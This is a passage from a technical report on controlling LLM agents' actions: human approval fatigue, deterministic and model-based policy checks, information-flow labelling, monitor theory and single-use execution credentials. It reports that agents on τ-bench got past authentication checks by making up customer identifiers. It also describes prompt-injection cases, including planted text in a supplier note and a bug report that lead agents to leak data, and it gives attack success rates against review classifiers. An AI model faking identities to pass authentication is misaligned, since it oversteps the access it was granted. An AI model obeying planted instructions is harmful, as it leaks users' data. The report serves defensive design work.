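Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps.

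A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 cases. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57% did. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan didn't test on real people. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's study supports the assumption, but a company would have to measure its own reviewers to find the best number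 of requests to send them.

One way to ask for approval less often is to run commands in a sandbox and automatically approve those that stay inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The safety of this approach depends on the sandbox's settings.

The remaining prompts should show what the action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

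Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
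| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step, replacing a log with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 points after adjustment, but the uncertainty range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all requests in the test were harmful. Reviewers at work see far fewer harmful requests, so they may be less alert.

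A builder also has to decide how a person's answer to one request should affect later ones. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk, its fit with the task and the agent's environment. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or the agent's whole approach, so that the agent doesn't return with a variation of the same plan. Human review is also slow, and the facts behind a request can change while the person decides.

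### Should only deterministic code decide?

An article published by O'Reilly argues that the final check must be ordinary code. Detecting malicious instructions is an open-ended problem because an attacker can disguise them in endless ways, whereas whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer. With a limit of $50,000, the code rejects an invoice for $1.2 million no matter what persuaded the agent to approve it. If a second model made the final check instead, someone could fool it too.

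Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, reached a similar conclusion when auto mode launched. He objected that AI-based protection can give different answers to the same question, and preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). After the August study, he accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that it allowed and asked for more independent evidence (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

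In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks using planted instructions succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is encouraging but hard to credit to the classifier, because the models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks even with the checks switched off. The effect of a model judge is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The reviewer prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but a rate of almost 6% would be too high for actions that nobody can undo.

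The main reply is that rules can't anticipate every case. The invoice rule in the O'Reilly article sends any invoice above $10,000 to a person, so a false invoice for $9,000 from an approved supplier would pass unless another rule caught it. The article acknowledges that some questions, such as whether an email is a phishing attempt, can't be reduced to fields and limits. It recommends keeping the model's judgement for these and limiting the damage through reversible actions and human review.

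A rule can also become wrong without anyone editing it. The same article describes ForcedLeak, an attack that security researchers demonstrated on Salesforce's agent platform in 2025. The platform permitted data transfers only to a list of trusted domains, but one of them had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Because the domain was still on the list, the platform allowed data to be sent to it.

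Users may also write weak rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than review by a model or approval of each action.

In Yang and colleagues' results, the model judges improved greatly once the added sentence named the permitted owner and environment, but they still missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions. If the ownership records are correct, code that compares an item's recorded owner with the permitted owner would catch every action on someone else's item. Code should therefore enforce any restriction that can be expressed as a field, and a model should judge only the rest. OpenAgentFlow similarly uses a large model to decide only the risky or unclear calls.

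*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, includes accounts from customers who combine auto mode with fixed rules and human review. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic also recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production.

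Although people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, this advice makes sense if reviews are rare and the reviewer knows that the change matters. None of these studies tested that situation. For the cost-cutting agent, a fixed rule could forbid terminating any server on a protected list, and a model could judge whether "cut the bill" covers stopping a particular test server. A year's commitment to discounted capacity is a good decision to give a person, who should first see the total cost and the usage figures behind the proposal.

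## Giving the check enough context

When Hossain and colleagues gave reviewers only a short description of each action, the reviewers approved more than half of the harmful ones. Software checks have the same weakness, because even a correct rule fails if it depends on information the check never receives.

The facts a check needs depend on the violation. The table separates four kinds of context and gives a violation that each one reveals.

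| Context | Violation it reveals | Why the check needs this context |
|---|---|---|
| The call itself | A $5,000 refund when the limit is $100 | The amount is an argument of the call |
| The session so far | Emailing an outsider after reading a confidential customer record | The rules allow each step on its own |
| The origin of the data | Sending meeting notes to a new contractor at an address taken from a stranger's email | The same calls in the same order would be correct if the user had supplied the address |
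| The live state of the target | Terminating a server that other programs use | Those programs appear in neither the call nor the agent's earlier steps |

More of one kind of context doesn't make up for a lack of another. Even with a complete record of the session, the check can't protect the busy server if the agent never looked up what depends on it. A perfect map of dependencies doesn't show where an email address came from.

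### Scoring each step of a path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy function, π(A, P, s, Σ), that gives the probability that a proposed step s violates a policy, based on the agent A, its path P so far and the shared state Σ. Each step in P has a type, an input and an output, but the proposed step has no output yet because it hasn't run.

One of their example policies guards against data leaks. Every tool that reads data has a sensitivity level. If the proposed step sends data outside the company, the policy returns the highest level read so far, divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, and an agent preparing a report for a partner takes three steps:

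| Proposed step | Highest level read before it | Access list | Leak policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public product catalogue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read a confidential customer record (level 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email the partner | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The access list ignores the path and allows the agent to use all three tools, so it returns 0 at every step. If the agent had emailed the partner before opening the customer record, the leak policy would also have returned 0 at every step.

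The shared state, Σ, matters when no single agent's path contains the violation. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisory and trading sides apart. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent, the trading agent's own path contains nothing suspicious. The violation is visible only in a record that covers both agents, so Σ holds facts such as who has read which category of data. Σ doesn't automatically include the live state of a target, so a builder would have to add the server's dependencies.

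An action usually falls under several policies, and Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores with

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Suppose a second policy returns 1 for any external action that no person has approved. The email then scores 1 − (0.25 × 0) = 1. After approval the second policy returns 0, but the email still scores 0.75, and whether it goes out depends on the threshold the company has chosen. The formula treats violations of different policies as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, even if all ten scores result from the same harmless feature of the call. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of policies can therefore block actions that no single policy would block.

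The paper by Kaptein and colleagues is conceptual and reports no experiment. Nobody has shown that a score of 0.75 corresponds to a violation in three cases out of four. Showing this would require many recorded runs with the violations marked. In their product, the scores indicate only how serious a concern is. For now, a builder can get most of the benefit from yes-or-no rules, which they expect to make up the large majority of rules.

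Such rules rarely need the whole path. The engine can instead keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps, and update them after each step. *ActGov* (2026), a system for validating agents' actions, similarly reduces the history to a finite set of records before it applies a policy. Policies that depend only on the agent, such as whether it has a registered owner, can run once before the task starts. Kaptein and colleagues also put working-hours limits in this group, but a task that starts before closing time can run past it, so that check is worth repeating.

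### What a monitor can enforce in principle

An engine that keeps a few values between steps is a kind of automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads a sequence of events. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) used automata to work out what any such monitor can achieve. Schneider's monitor observes a program as it runs and stops it before a step that would break the policy. The monitor has no information about future steps or about what the program might have done instead.

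In one of Schneider's examples, which is almost exactly the session case, a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The automaton has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts every step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. There it accepts every step except a send. If the program then tries to send, the automaton has no valid move and the monitor halts the program.

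Schneider proved that monitors like this can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A policy has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it. If P(τ) means that run τ is acceptable, then whenever P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
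- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that depend on an agent's history can meet these conditions, and Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control as an example. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" does not qualify, because an answer could always come later. Adding a deadline of 24 hours turns it into a safety property. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce the deadline, because it can't make the agent answer or keep time from passing. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no monitor that enforces them.

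The monitor also cannot determine exactly how information flows. Suppose an agent reads a confidential record and then writes to a partner, "No problems found." Whether this reveals anything about the record depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all external email after the agent reads the record. This prevents a leak through email but also blocks a harmless message about a meeting.

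A monitor that can do more than halt the program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They required a monitor to be sound, so that every resulting run obeys the policy, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. In this report's terms, a sound monitor has a miss rate of zero and a transparent one has a false-block rate of zero.

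If a rule requires every payment to have a matching entry in the accounts, a run that stops after the payment breaks the rule, but the same run obeys it once the agent adds the entry. A monitor that can only halt the run must either forbid the payment or risk leaving it without an entry. A monitor that can suppress and insert actions can hold the payment back until the entry arrives and then release both. Atomix's queue for outgoing emails works on the same principle.

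These results describe the best possible monitor, and current monitors fall short of it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) rates runtime monitors such as AgentSpec as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. An agent can therefore pass every check and still leave a task in a bad state.

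### Tracking where data came from

The rule against sending after reading blocks too much because it ignores what the message contains. It also misses violations that don't involve confidential data. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models on τ-bench got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. A made-up identifier can have the right format and even belong to a real customer, but it can be detected because it came from neither the customer nor a database.

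*Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, handles this with an automaton that can store values. Each rule names a tool and a condition on the call, and can save a field from the result if the call succeeds. For example, a builder could save the customer number from a successful login and allow a refund only if its customer number matches. Trident's monitor records the source of each saved value itself and doesn't rely on a model's statement about it. The same condition can also use labels on the data and declared external facts.

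Labels are the more general technique. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to all data an agent processes. The integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. The confidentiality label records who may read it, using either a public/secret marking or a list of people. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

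A language model makes this difficult because anything in its input can influence anything in its output. Once a single untrusted email enters the conversation, every later call is suspect. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping such data away from the main model:

1. A tool returns data with labels. If the data would make the conversation's labels stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
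2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES then looks up the value and its labels, and the policy engine decides whether the call may run.
3. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a second model without any tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

Planted text can make the second model answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", but a yes-or-no answer can't contain a new instruction, so FIDES can apply looser rules to it than to free text.

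The method better suits tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads. Forwarding the latest invoice to the accounts department takes the same tool calls whatever the invoice contains. But to "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the agent has to read the list before it can choose its next action. If outsiders can add items to that list, the policy has to block consequential actions, require a person's approval, or allow them despite the risk.

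Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every planted instruction in the benchmark. With the policy checks off, practical attacks got through all the designs they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data is not enough without a policy. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the checks off, no policy blocked anything, but the extra machinery still led FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent. Both models are old, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that stronger models handle hidden variables better.

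In keeping with Schneider's result, FIDES enforces safety properties and a guarantee narrower than exact information flow. The guarantee covers data passed into a call, but not everything an observer could infer from the fact that the call took place. Costa and colleagues consider this enough to stop most practical attacks. FIDES also doesn't catch an agent's own mistakes. If every figure the cost-cutting agent read came from a trusted source, the label checks would not stop it from terminating the busy server.

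CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. One model writes the whole plan as a program from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools extracts values from untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks each value's sources and checks them before every tool call. Planted text can change a value but can't add a step, because the plan is written before any model reads the untrusted data. This order also makes an open-ended request such as the to-do list hard for CaMeL, since it has to plan the steps before any model has read the list.

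### FIDES in a product

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announces FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework and gives an example. An agent that sorts bug reports on a public code repository can read reports, read and write files, and post public comments. An attacker files a report with planted instructions to open a file of secrets and post the contents.

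The tool that reads reports labels the text as untrusted and public. The planted text may fool the model into opening the secrets file. FIDES allows this, but the file's contents are labelled "private". The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person. If the planted text had told the agent to overwrite a file, FIDES would have refused because the writing tool doesn't accept untrusted input. Both decisions depend on the labels, so the model doesn't have to recognise the attack.

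The same example shows how a label can be too broad. The agent has the file-reading tool partly so it can quote source code in its comments. But the tool labels every file as private, so quoting even a harmless line in a public comment triggers a block or a request for approval. A builder would have to label files individually to avoid this.

Microsoft lists further limits. A tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so if the builder forgets a label, the protection is lost without any error. One untrusted report also taints the rest of the run unless the builder drops the taint. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model, which requires a second model call and leaves the agent to work from summaries.

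### Do runtime filters lack context?

He and Yu argue that existing runtime filters can't judge whether an action is appropriate, because they lack "system-wide context, resource semantics, or multi-agent coordination". They name AARM as an example and rate its use of context as partial.

The criticism is wrong about the session, because AARM requires a session record that gives the policy the agent's earlier actions, the sensitivity of the data it has read and, when available, the user's original request. The system has to treat data it can't classify as having the highest sensitivity level. One of Errico's sample rules, a version of Schneider's automaton with narrower conditions, blocks email to outside addresses once the session contains personal data. The software company Airia (2026) says its gateway conforms to AARM and checks each action against session context.

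AARM also sorts actions into four categories according to how context affects the decision:

| Category | Fixed policy | Session context | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Hard limit | Ignored | Deny | Dropping the production database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allows the action | Conflicts with the request | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading personal data |
| Context-dependent allow | Denies the action | Clearly matches the request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting records after the user said "clean up my test data" |
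| Context-dependent defer | Either | Missing or contradictory | Wait | Changing a credential outside the usual maintenance window |

In Cedar, a missing field can disable a rule that forbids an action. To prevent this, an AARM system must defer the action if a rule refers to a field with no value. It must also defer if two rules of equal priority disagree. If nothing resolves the question in time, the system denies the action by default.

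The "allow" category is riskier because context loosens a rule. Anthropic's classifier made most of its examined mistakes on this kind of question, when it treated a vague request as consent. Errico's optional measure of drift doesn't show whether the user authorised an action, because it only measures how similar the request and the action are in meaning. A model turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the system calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A call to terminate an idle server and a call to terminate a busy one differ only in an identifier, so they would get nearly the same score.

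He and Yu have a point about the live state of the target. AARM's session context consists of the request, earlier actions, the data accessed, tool outputs and the people or resources mentioned. It includes a server's dependencies only if the agent happened to look them up. OpenKedge retrieves them itself, along with current traffic. In a second simulation, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic, and OpenKedge rejected the proposal because of the load.

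Still, the airline checks by Reddy and colleagues show that this is a gap in AARM's requirements rather than a limit of runtime filters. OpenKedge also has a gap, because it governs proposals to change something, and reading a confidential record changes nothing. Its context, as described by He and Yu, covers recent state, dependencies and timing, so a builder who wants to stop the email that follows such a read would have to add the agent's reads to the context. Either design can use all four kinds of context if someone supplies them.

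### A comparison with simulated robots

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, measured how much context can help a check catch unauthorised actions. They simulated a mobile robot with an arm in four settings, including one shared with people. In about half of 1,000 trials, the agent tried to act without a required permission, enter a forbidden zone or handle a restricted object. Static rules intercepted 59.5% of these actions, and context-aware checks intercepted 96.2%.

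The static rules missed violations that depended on the circumstances, such as entering a zone that was forbidden only in the current setting, or acting without a person's approval. The added context was therefore the setting and the approval record, not the data the robot had read or the source of that data. When Qin and colleagues removed the approval check from their system in a separate test, the interception rate fell from 0.972 to 0.793.

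Three systems scored 0.962: the one Qin and colleagues propose and imitations of two earlier filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard. All three used the same rules before execution, so their scores amount to a single result. The size of the gap between these systems and the static rules also depends on the mix of violations. The static rules would have done better if the test had included more missing permissions and fewer forbidden zones.

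None of the checks blocked a legitimate action. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions, and expect false blocks in real use. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can't enforce a condition it has no data about. We can learn little from it about how accurate context-aware checks would be in an office, where it is often hard to tell what the user meant.

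### What more context costs

How long a check takes depends mostly on where the facts it needs are stored. In the robot simulation, the checks before execution averaged 0.47 microseconds because every fact was already in memory. OpenKedge took 11 milliseconds to evaluate a policy under load, on a system that works out its current state from its own event log. Asking another service for live data adds that service's response time. A stored copy is faster but may be out of date, and even fresh data can change between the check and the action. Errico estimates that measuring drift with embeddings could add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action. Long sessions accumulate context, so a builder has to summarise it or keep only the values that the rules use.

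Keeping only those values also helps with privacy. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit trail of an agent's steps contains the sensitive data that the policy is supposed to protect. They suggest storing decisions and labels where auditors can easily read them, and keeping the contents of each step under stricter control for investigations. AARM adds to this problem by requiring each signed receipt to include the context at the time of the decision, including earlier tool outputs. A builder who follows this literally would copy a customer record that the agent read once into the receipt for every later action. The label "personal data" is enough for the rule about outside email.

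More context also gives an attacker more inputs to manipulate. Errico recommends linking the entries in the session record with cryptographic hashes, so that anyone can detect later changes. This doesn't help if an entry was false from the start, for example because it came from a web page's false claim that the user had approved a transfer. Actions that are forbidden in every context are safe from this kind of deception. For other actions, a builder can let untrusted data make a decision stricter but never more permissive. An attacker could still cause needless blocks, as a single planted bug report can in FIDES, but could not gain permission for an action.

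The agent must not control these facts, just as it must not control the fraud-review field in the refund rule. If the cost-cutting agent can edit tags, it could mark a server as "unused" and then get permission to terminate it. The traffic the server is receiving is a safer input.

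## Tying an approval to the exact change that is made

A check can apply the right rule to the right facts and still fail to control the change that follows. After the approval, a faulty function could replace an idle server's identifier with a busy one's, a retry could buy a year's discounted capacity twice, or an attacker could use the function's broad key on servers the policy engine never evaluated.

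*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about flaws of this kind, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed after the approval. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, and OpenClaw got approval for a run on one machine but carried it out on another. In the other five, something did change after the approval, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are.

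OpenKedge narrows this gap by turning each approval into a credential that works only for the approved change.

### How OpenKedge would terminate an idle server

In the simulation by He and Yu, the engine rejected the proposal to terminate the busy server, so the later steps never ran. A proposal for an idle server would go through the whole pipeline:

1. The agent submits a proposal to terminate the server. It holds no key that could do this.
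2. OpenKedge looks up what is connected to the server in AWS Config, a service that tracks a customer's cloud resources, and gets current traffic from AWS's load balancer.
3. The policy engine evaluates the proposal against rules written in Cedar. It can approve the proposal, reject it or send it to a person.
4. After an approval, OpenKedge writes an execution contract, C = (a, R, T), which names the permitted action a, the resource R and the time limit T.
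5. OpenKedge asks AWS's Security Token Service for a temporary credential restricted to the terms of the contract.
6. The agent's software calls `TerminateInstances` with this credential, and AWS checks the call against it.
7. OpenKedge records the outcome and links it to the records of the earlier steps.

A contract for this termination might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action (a) | `ec2:TerminateInstances` |
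| Resource (R) | Server `i-0aaa1111` in the company's account |
| Time limit (T) | 10:00 to 10:15 |

The Security Token Service sets the time limit when it issues the credential. A short policy attached to the credential sets the other two:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/i-0aaa1111"
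  }]
}
```

Such a policy can only narrow the permissions of an existing role, so the company still needs a role that can terminate servers. Only OpenKedge should be able to use that role.

| Call made with the credential | AWS's response |
|---|---|
| Terminate `i-0aaa1111` at 10:02 | Accepts |
| Terminate the busy server | Refuses, because the resource is different |
| Stop `i-0aaa1111` | Refuses, because the action is different |
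| Terminate `i-0aaa1111` at 10:20 | Refuses, because the credential has expired |
| Send the approved call a second time at 10:03 | Accepts |
| Terminate `i-0aaa1111` at 10:10, after a program began using it at 10:05 | Accepts |

AWS accepts the repeated call because the contract doesn't limit how many times it can be used. Repeating a termination does no further harm, but a contract that permits buying capacity could let a faulty function buy the capacity several times before 10:15. AWS also accepts the call after a program has begun using the server, because the credential has no condition about dependencies. A shorter time limit makes both problems less likely but not impossible.

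The contract has no separate field for arguments either. If the approved action is to shrink a group of servers to eight, the credential may also allow the agent to shrink it to zero. A builder can add the number to the contract, but AWS can enforce it only if AWS policies support a condition on that argument.

### Getting the credential and keeping it safe

An agent must identify itself before it can request a credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a separate starting identity that proves which program is making the request but doesn't permit any action. An identity that could also change systems would be the kind of broad, permanent key the design is meant to remove.

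Someone who steals a temporary credential can use it until it expires. One defence, DPoP, ties the credential to a private key, which the caller must use to sign a fresh proof for each request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested one implementation on eight prepared cases, including a stolen credential without the private key, a reused proof and an attempt to exceed the permitted action. All eight gave the specified result. The tests don't show how often thieves would also get the private key. People wrote the permitted actions for each task, so the tests also don't show whether software could work them out from a user's request.

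### A record that connects the decision to the change

An ordinary cloud log might show that an account terminated a server at 10:02. To find out why, an investigator would have to match this entry with the agent's conversation, the policy version and the state of the server at the time. OpenKedge links the proposal, the facts it looked up, the decision, the contract and the outcome in one chain, which it stores in AWS's logging service.

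Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and in practice it changes if the data changes. If someone later edits the proposal, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain can also recalculate the hashes, so the builder should keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it.

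He and Yu state that OpenKedge permits an action if and only if the action produces a verifiable record. But the outcome can't be recorded until AWS has acted, and the logging service could fail just after AWS terminates the server. It's safer to record the approved contract before the call and the outcome afterwards. If a contract has no recorded outcome, the operator then knows to check AWS directly.

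The record also has to contain enough to repeat the decision. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026), a second paper about OpenKedge, defines an entry that contains the proposal, the agent's reason, the decision, the action, a hash of the facts used and the hash of the previous entry. The builder can use the hash of the facts to check that a saved copy is unchanged, but can't recreate the facts from it, so they must be stored too, which creates privacy risks. In the paper's test, a separate script correctly reconstructed all 7,500 actions that OpenKedge had carried out.

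### How much the theorem proves

He and Yu define three invariants, conditions that should always hold. In their notation, E is the event log, Exec(C) is the set of events that carrying out contract C can produce, and S = f(E) is the system's state, calculated from the log.

- **Every logged change has a contract.** E ⊆ ⋃ Exec(C), taken over all the contracts that the policy approved.
- **Conflicting changes don't both happen.** If two contracts conflict, at most one can produce events.
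- **Approved changes eventually happen.** In a fair environment, every contract that has no conflict, or has the highest priority, produces at least one event.

Their theorem is that S contains only valid, non-conflicting changes that eventually take place. This follows almost directly from the invariants, so the harder question is whether a real system meets them.

The design guarantees the first invariant for the log, because OpenKedge rejects any outcome that has no matching contract. This guarantee doesn't extend to the cloud, because S describes only the log. Suppose an engineer's old key still works and a script uses it to terminate the busy server. OpenKedge can refuse to log the event, but that doesn't restore the server. The log would then still show the server as running, and a later decision based on the log could be wrong. Recording the event as unauthorised and alerting someone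 would be more useful.

The second invariant holds only if the software recognises every conflict. OpenKedge then ranks the rival proposals to decide which one proceeds. The third invariant requires the target to be available in time. If AWS is down from 10:00 to 10:15, the contract expires and the approved termination never happens.

Whether a change is valid also depends on the policy. If the rules don't mention dependencies, terminating the busy server counts as valid. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the policy engine, the source of context, the log or the software that calculates the state. He and Yu expect some attacks on the model, such as planted instructions, to succeed, and they rely on the contract to limit the damage.

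*Sovereign Agentic Loops* is more open about what the guarantee requires. He and Yu assume that every change goes through OpenKedge and that the context includes everything needed to judge safety. To meet the first assumption, a company has to give only OpenKedge the keys that can make changes. The second is harder to meet, because nobody can list every fact that might matter. Their proof that each executed action passed the policy doesn't use the second assumption, so it doesn't show that the policy's decisions were safe.

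### What the OpenKedge tests measured

In the first paper, He and Yu tested a reference system that manages the status of businesses, such as whether a shop is open, along with simulated cloud changes. They submitted 10,000 proposals from several actors at the same time. Repeated runs with the same input produced the same contracts, logs and final state. Evaluating a policy took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system peaked at 3,200 changes per second on a server with eight virtual processors.

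These figures suggest the policy engine would not slow down most agents, which rarely make thousands of changes per second. They don't measure how long AWS takes to issue a credential or carry out a call. The paper also gives no miss rate or false-block rate for the cloud scenarios it describes.

In the second paper, He and Yu prepared 7,500 harmless and 2,500 unsafe proposals for simulated cloud operations. The policy stopped 2,325 of the unsafe ones, and a second check, which compares the agent's stated reason with current data, stopped the other 175. For example, this check rejects a proposal to terminate a server for "high CPU utilization" if the server's load is only 15%. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds, of which policy evaluation took 6.8.

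Perfect blocking is a modest result here, because 2,325 of the proposals directly broke rules that OpenKedge already had and the other 175 contradicted the data it used. An agent can also give a true reason for a bad proposal. For example, the cost-cutting agent could correctly say that a server has almost no load, even though other programs depend on it.

Neither paper tests another control system on the same proposals. A fair comparison would give a runtime filter the same rules and dependency data. It would then introduce faults after approval, such as a changed server identifier, because the narrow credential is beneficial only when such faults occur.

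### Fixing the action before judging it

*From Intent to Execution Grant* specifies EBL-Core, a set of requirements that different systems can meet. Its terms are stricter than those of an OpenKedge contract. The paper's main example is a request to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from a company's account to a recipient called Alice.

Before a transfer is judged, software has to settle every detail that affects it. Here it proposes sending 7,500 USDC to Alice on a named network, with a maximum fee of 25. It puts these details into a standard form and calculates a hash that identifies this exact action. If anyone later changes the recipient to Bob, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies.

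The action must then satisfy two policies. A root policy sets limits that nobody can relax for a single decision, in this case a maximum transfer of 10,000 USDC. An operational policy can add restrictions, such as a lower maximum of 9,000, but can't remove those in the root policy. Both can require evidence. For this transfer, EBL-Core requires proof that Alice is on the list of approved recipients, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved. Each piece of evidence is valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts.

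If everything passes, the software writes a contract that records the decision and its conditions. The contract can't move any money. A separate component issues a grant, which permits this one transfer. An auditor can therefore store and verify the contract without holding anything that could trigger a payment.

A grant starts as "issued" and can permanently change to "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". When the payment software tries to use the grant, EBL-Core requires the same action, policy versions, evidence and context as before, and checks that they are still valid. The final check, the change to "consumed" and the payment must happen in one step. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines such a step as a function F(s, a) that takes the current state s and an action a and returns the decision and the resulting state. Because there is no intermediate state, nothing can change between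 the check and the effect.

In tests by Santos-Grueiro, three services accepted a grant issued for a different action when grants recorded only which approval was current. After a 30-line code change added the full action to the signed grant, the services refused all six such attempts.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* reports these tests of a small reference program:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
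| 34 fixed inputs, including malformed actions and invalid evidence | All 34 gave the expected decision and reason |
| 15 changes to contracts and grants, such as expiry or a second use | All 15 gave the specified result |
| 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use one grant simultaneously | Exactly one request succeeded in each trial |
| 100 races between using a grant and revoking it | No effect occurred after a revocation |

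The tests show that the requirements are precise enough to program, but the program covers only transfers, keeps its grants in memory and produces a test effect instead of a real payment. A real payment service may not be able to join the one-step operation. If the software marks a grant as consumed and then crashes, it may be unclear whether the money moved. The service would have to check the grant itself, or at least accept a retry key.

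*From Intent to Execution Grant* does not claim that EBL-Core understands what the user wanted, that valid evidence is true, that every payment goes through the check, or that the payment software follows the grant. If an earlier step misread the request and chose the wrong recipient, EBL-Core would still protect that transfer from any later alteration.

The paper also defines levels that can help a buyer evaluate a product. A product at level 0 returns only a decision and a reason. At level 1 the decision applies to one exact action, and level 2 adds the single-use grant. A product must reach at least level 2 before its vendor can claim that it controls the release of authority as EBL-Core requires.

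### Checking an approval again just before the action

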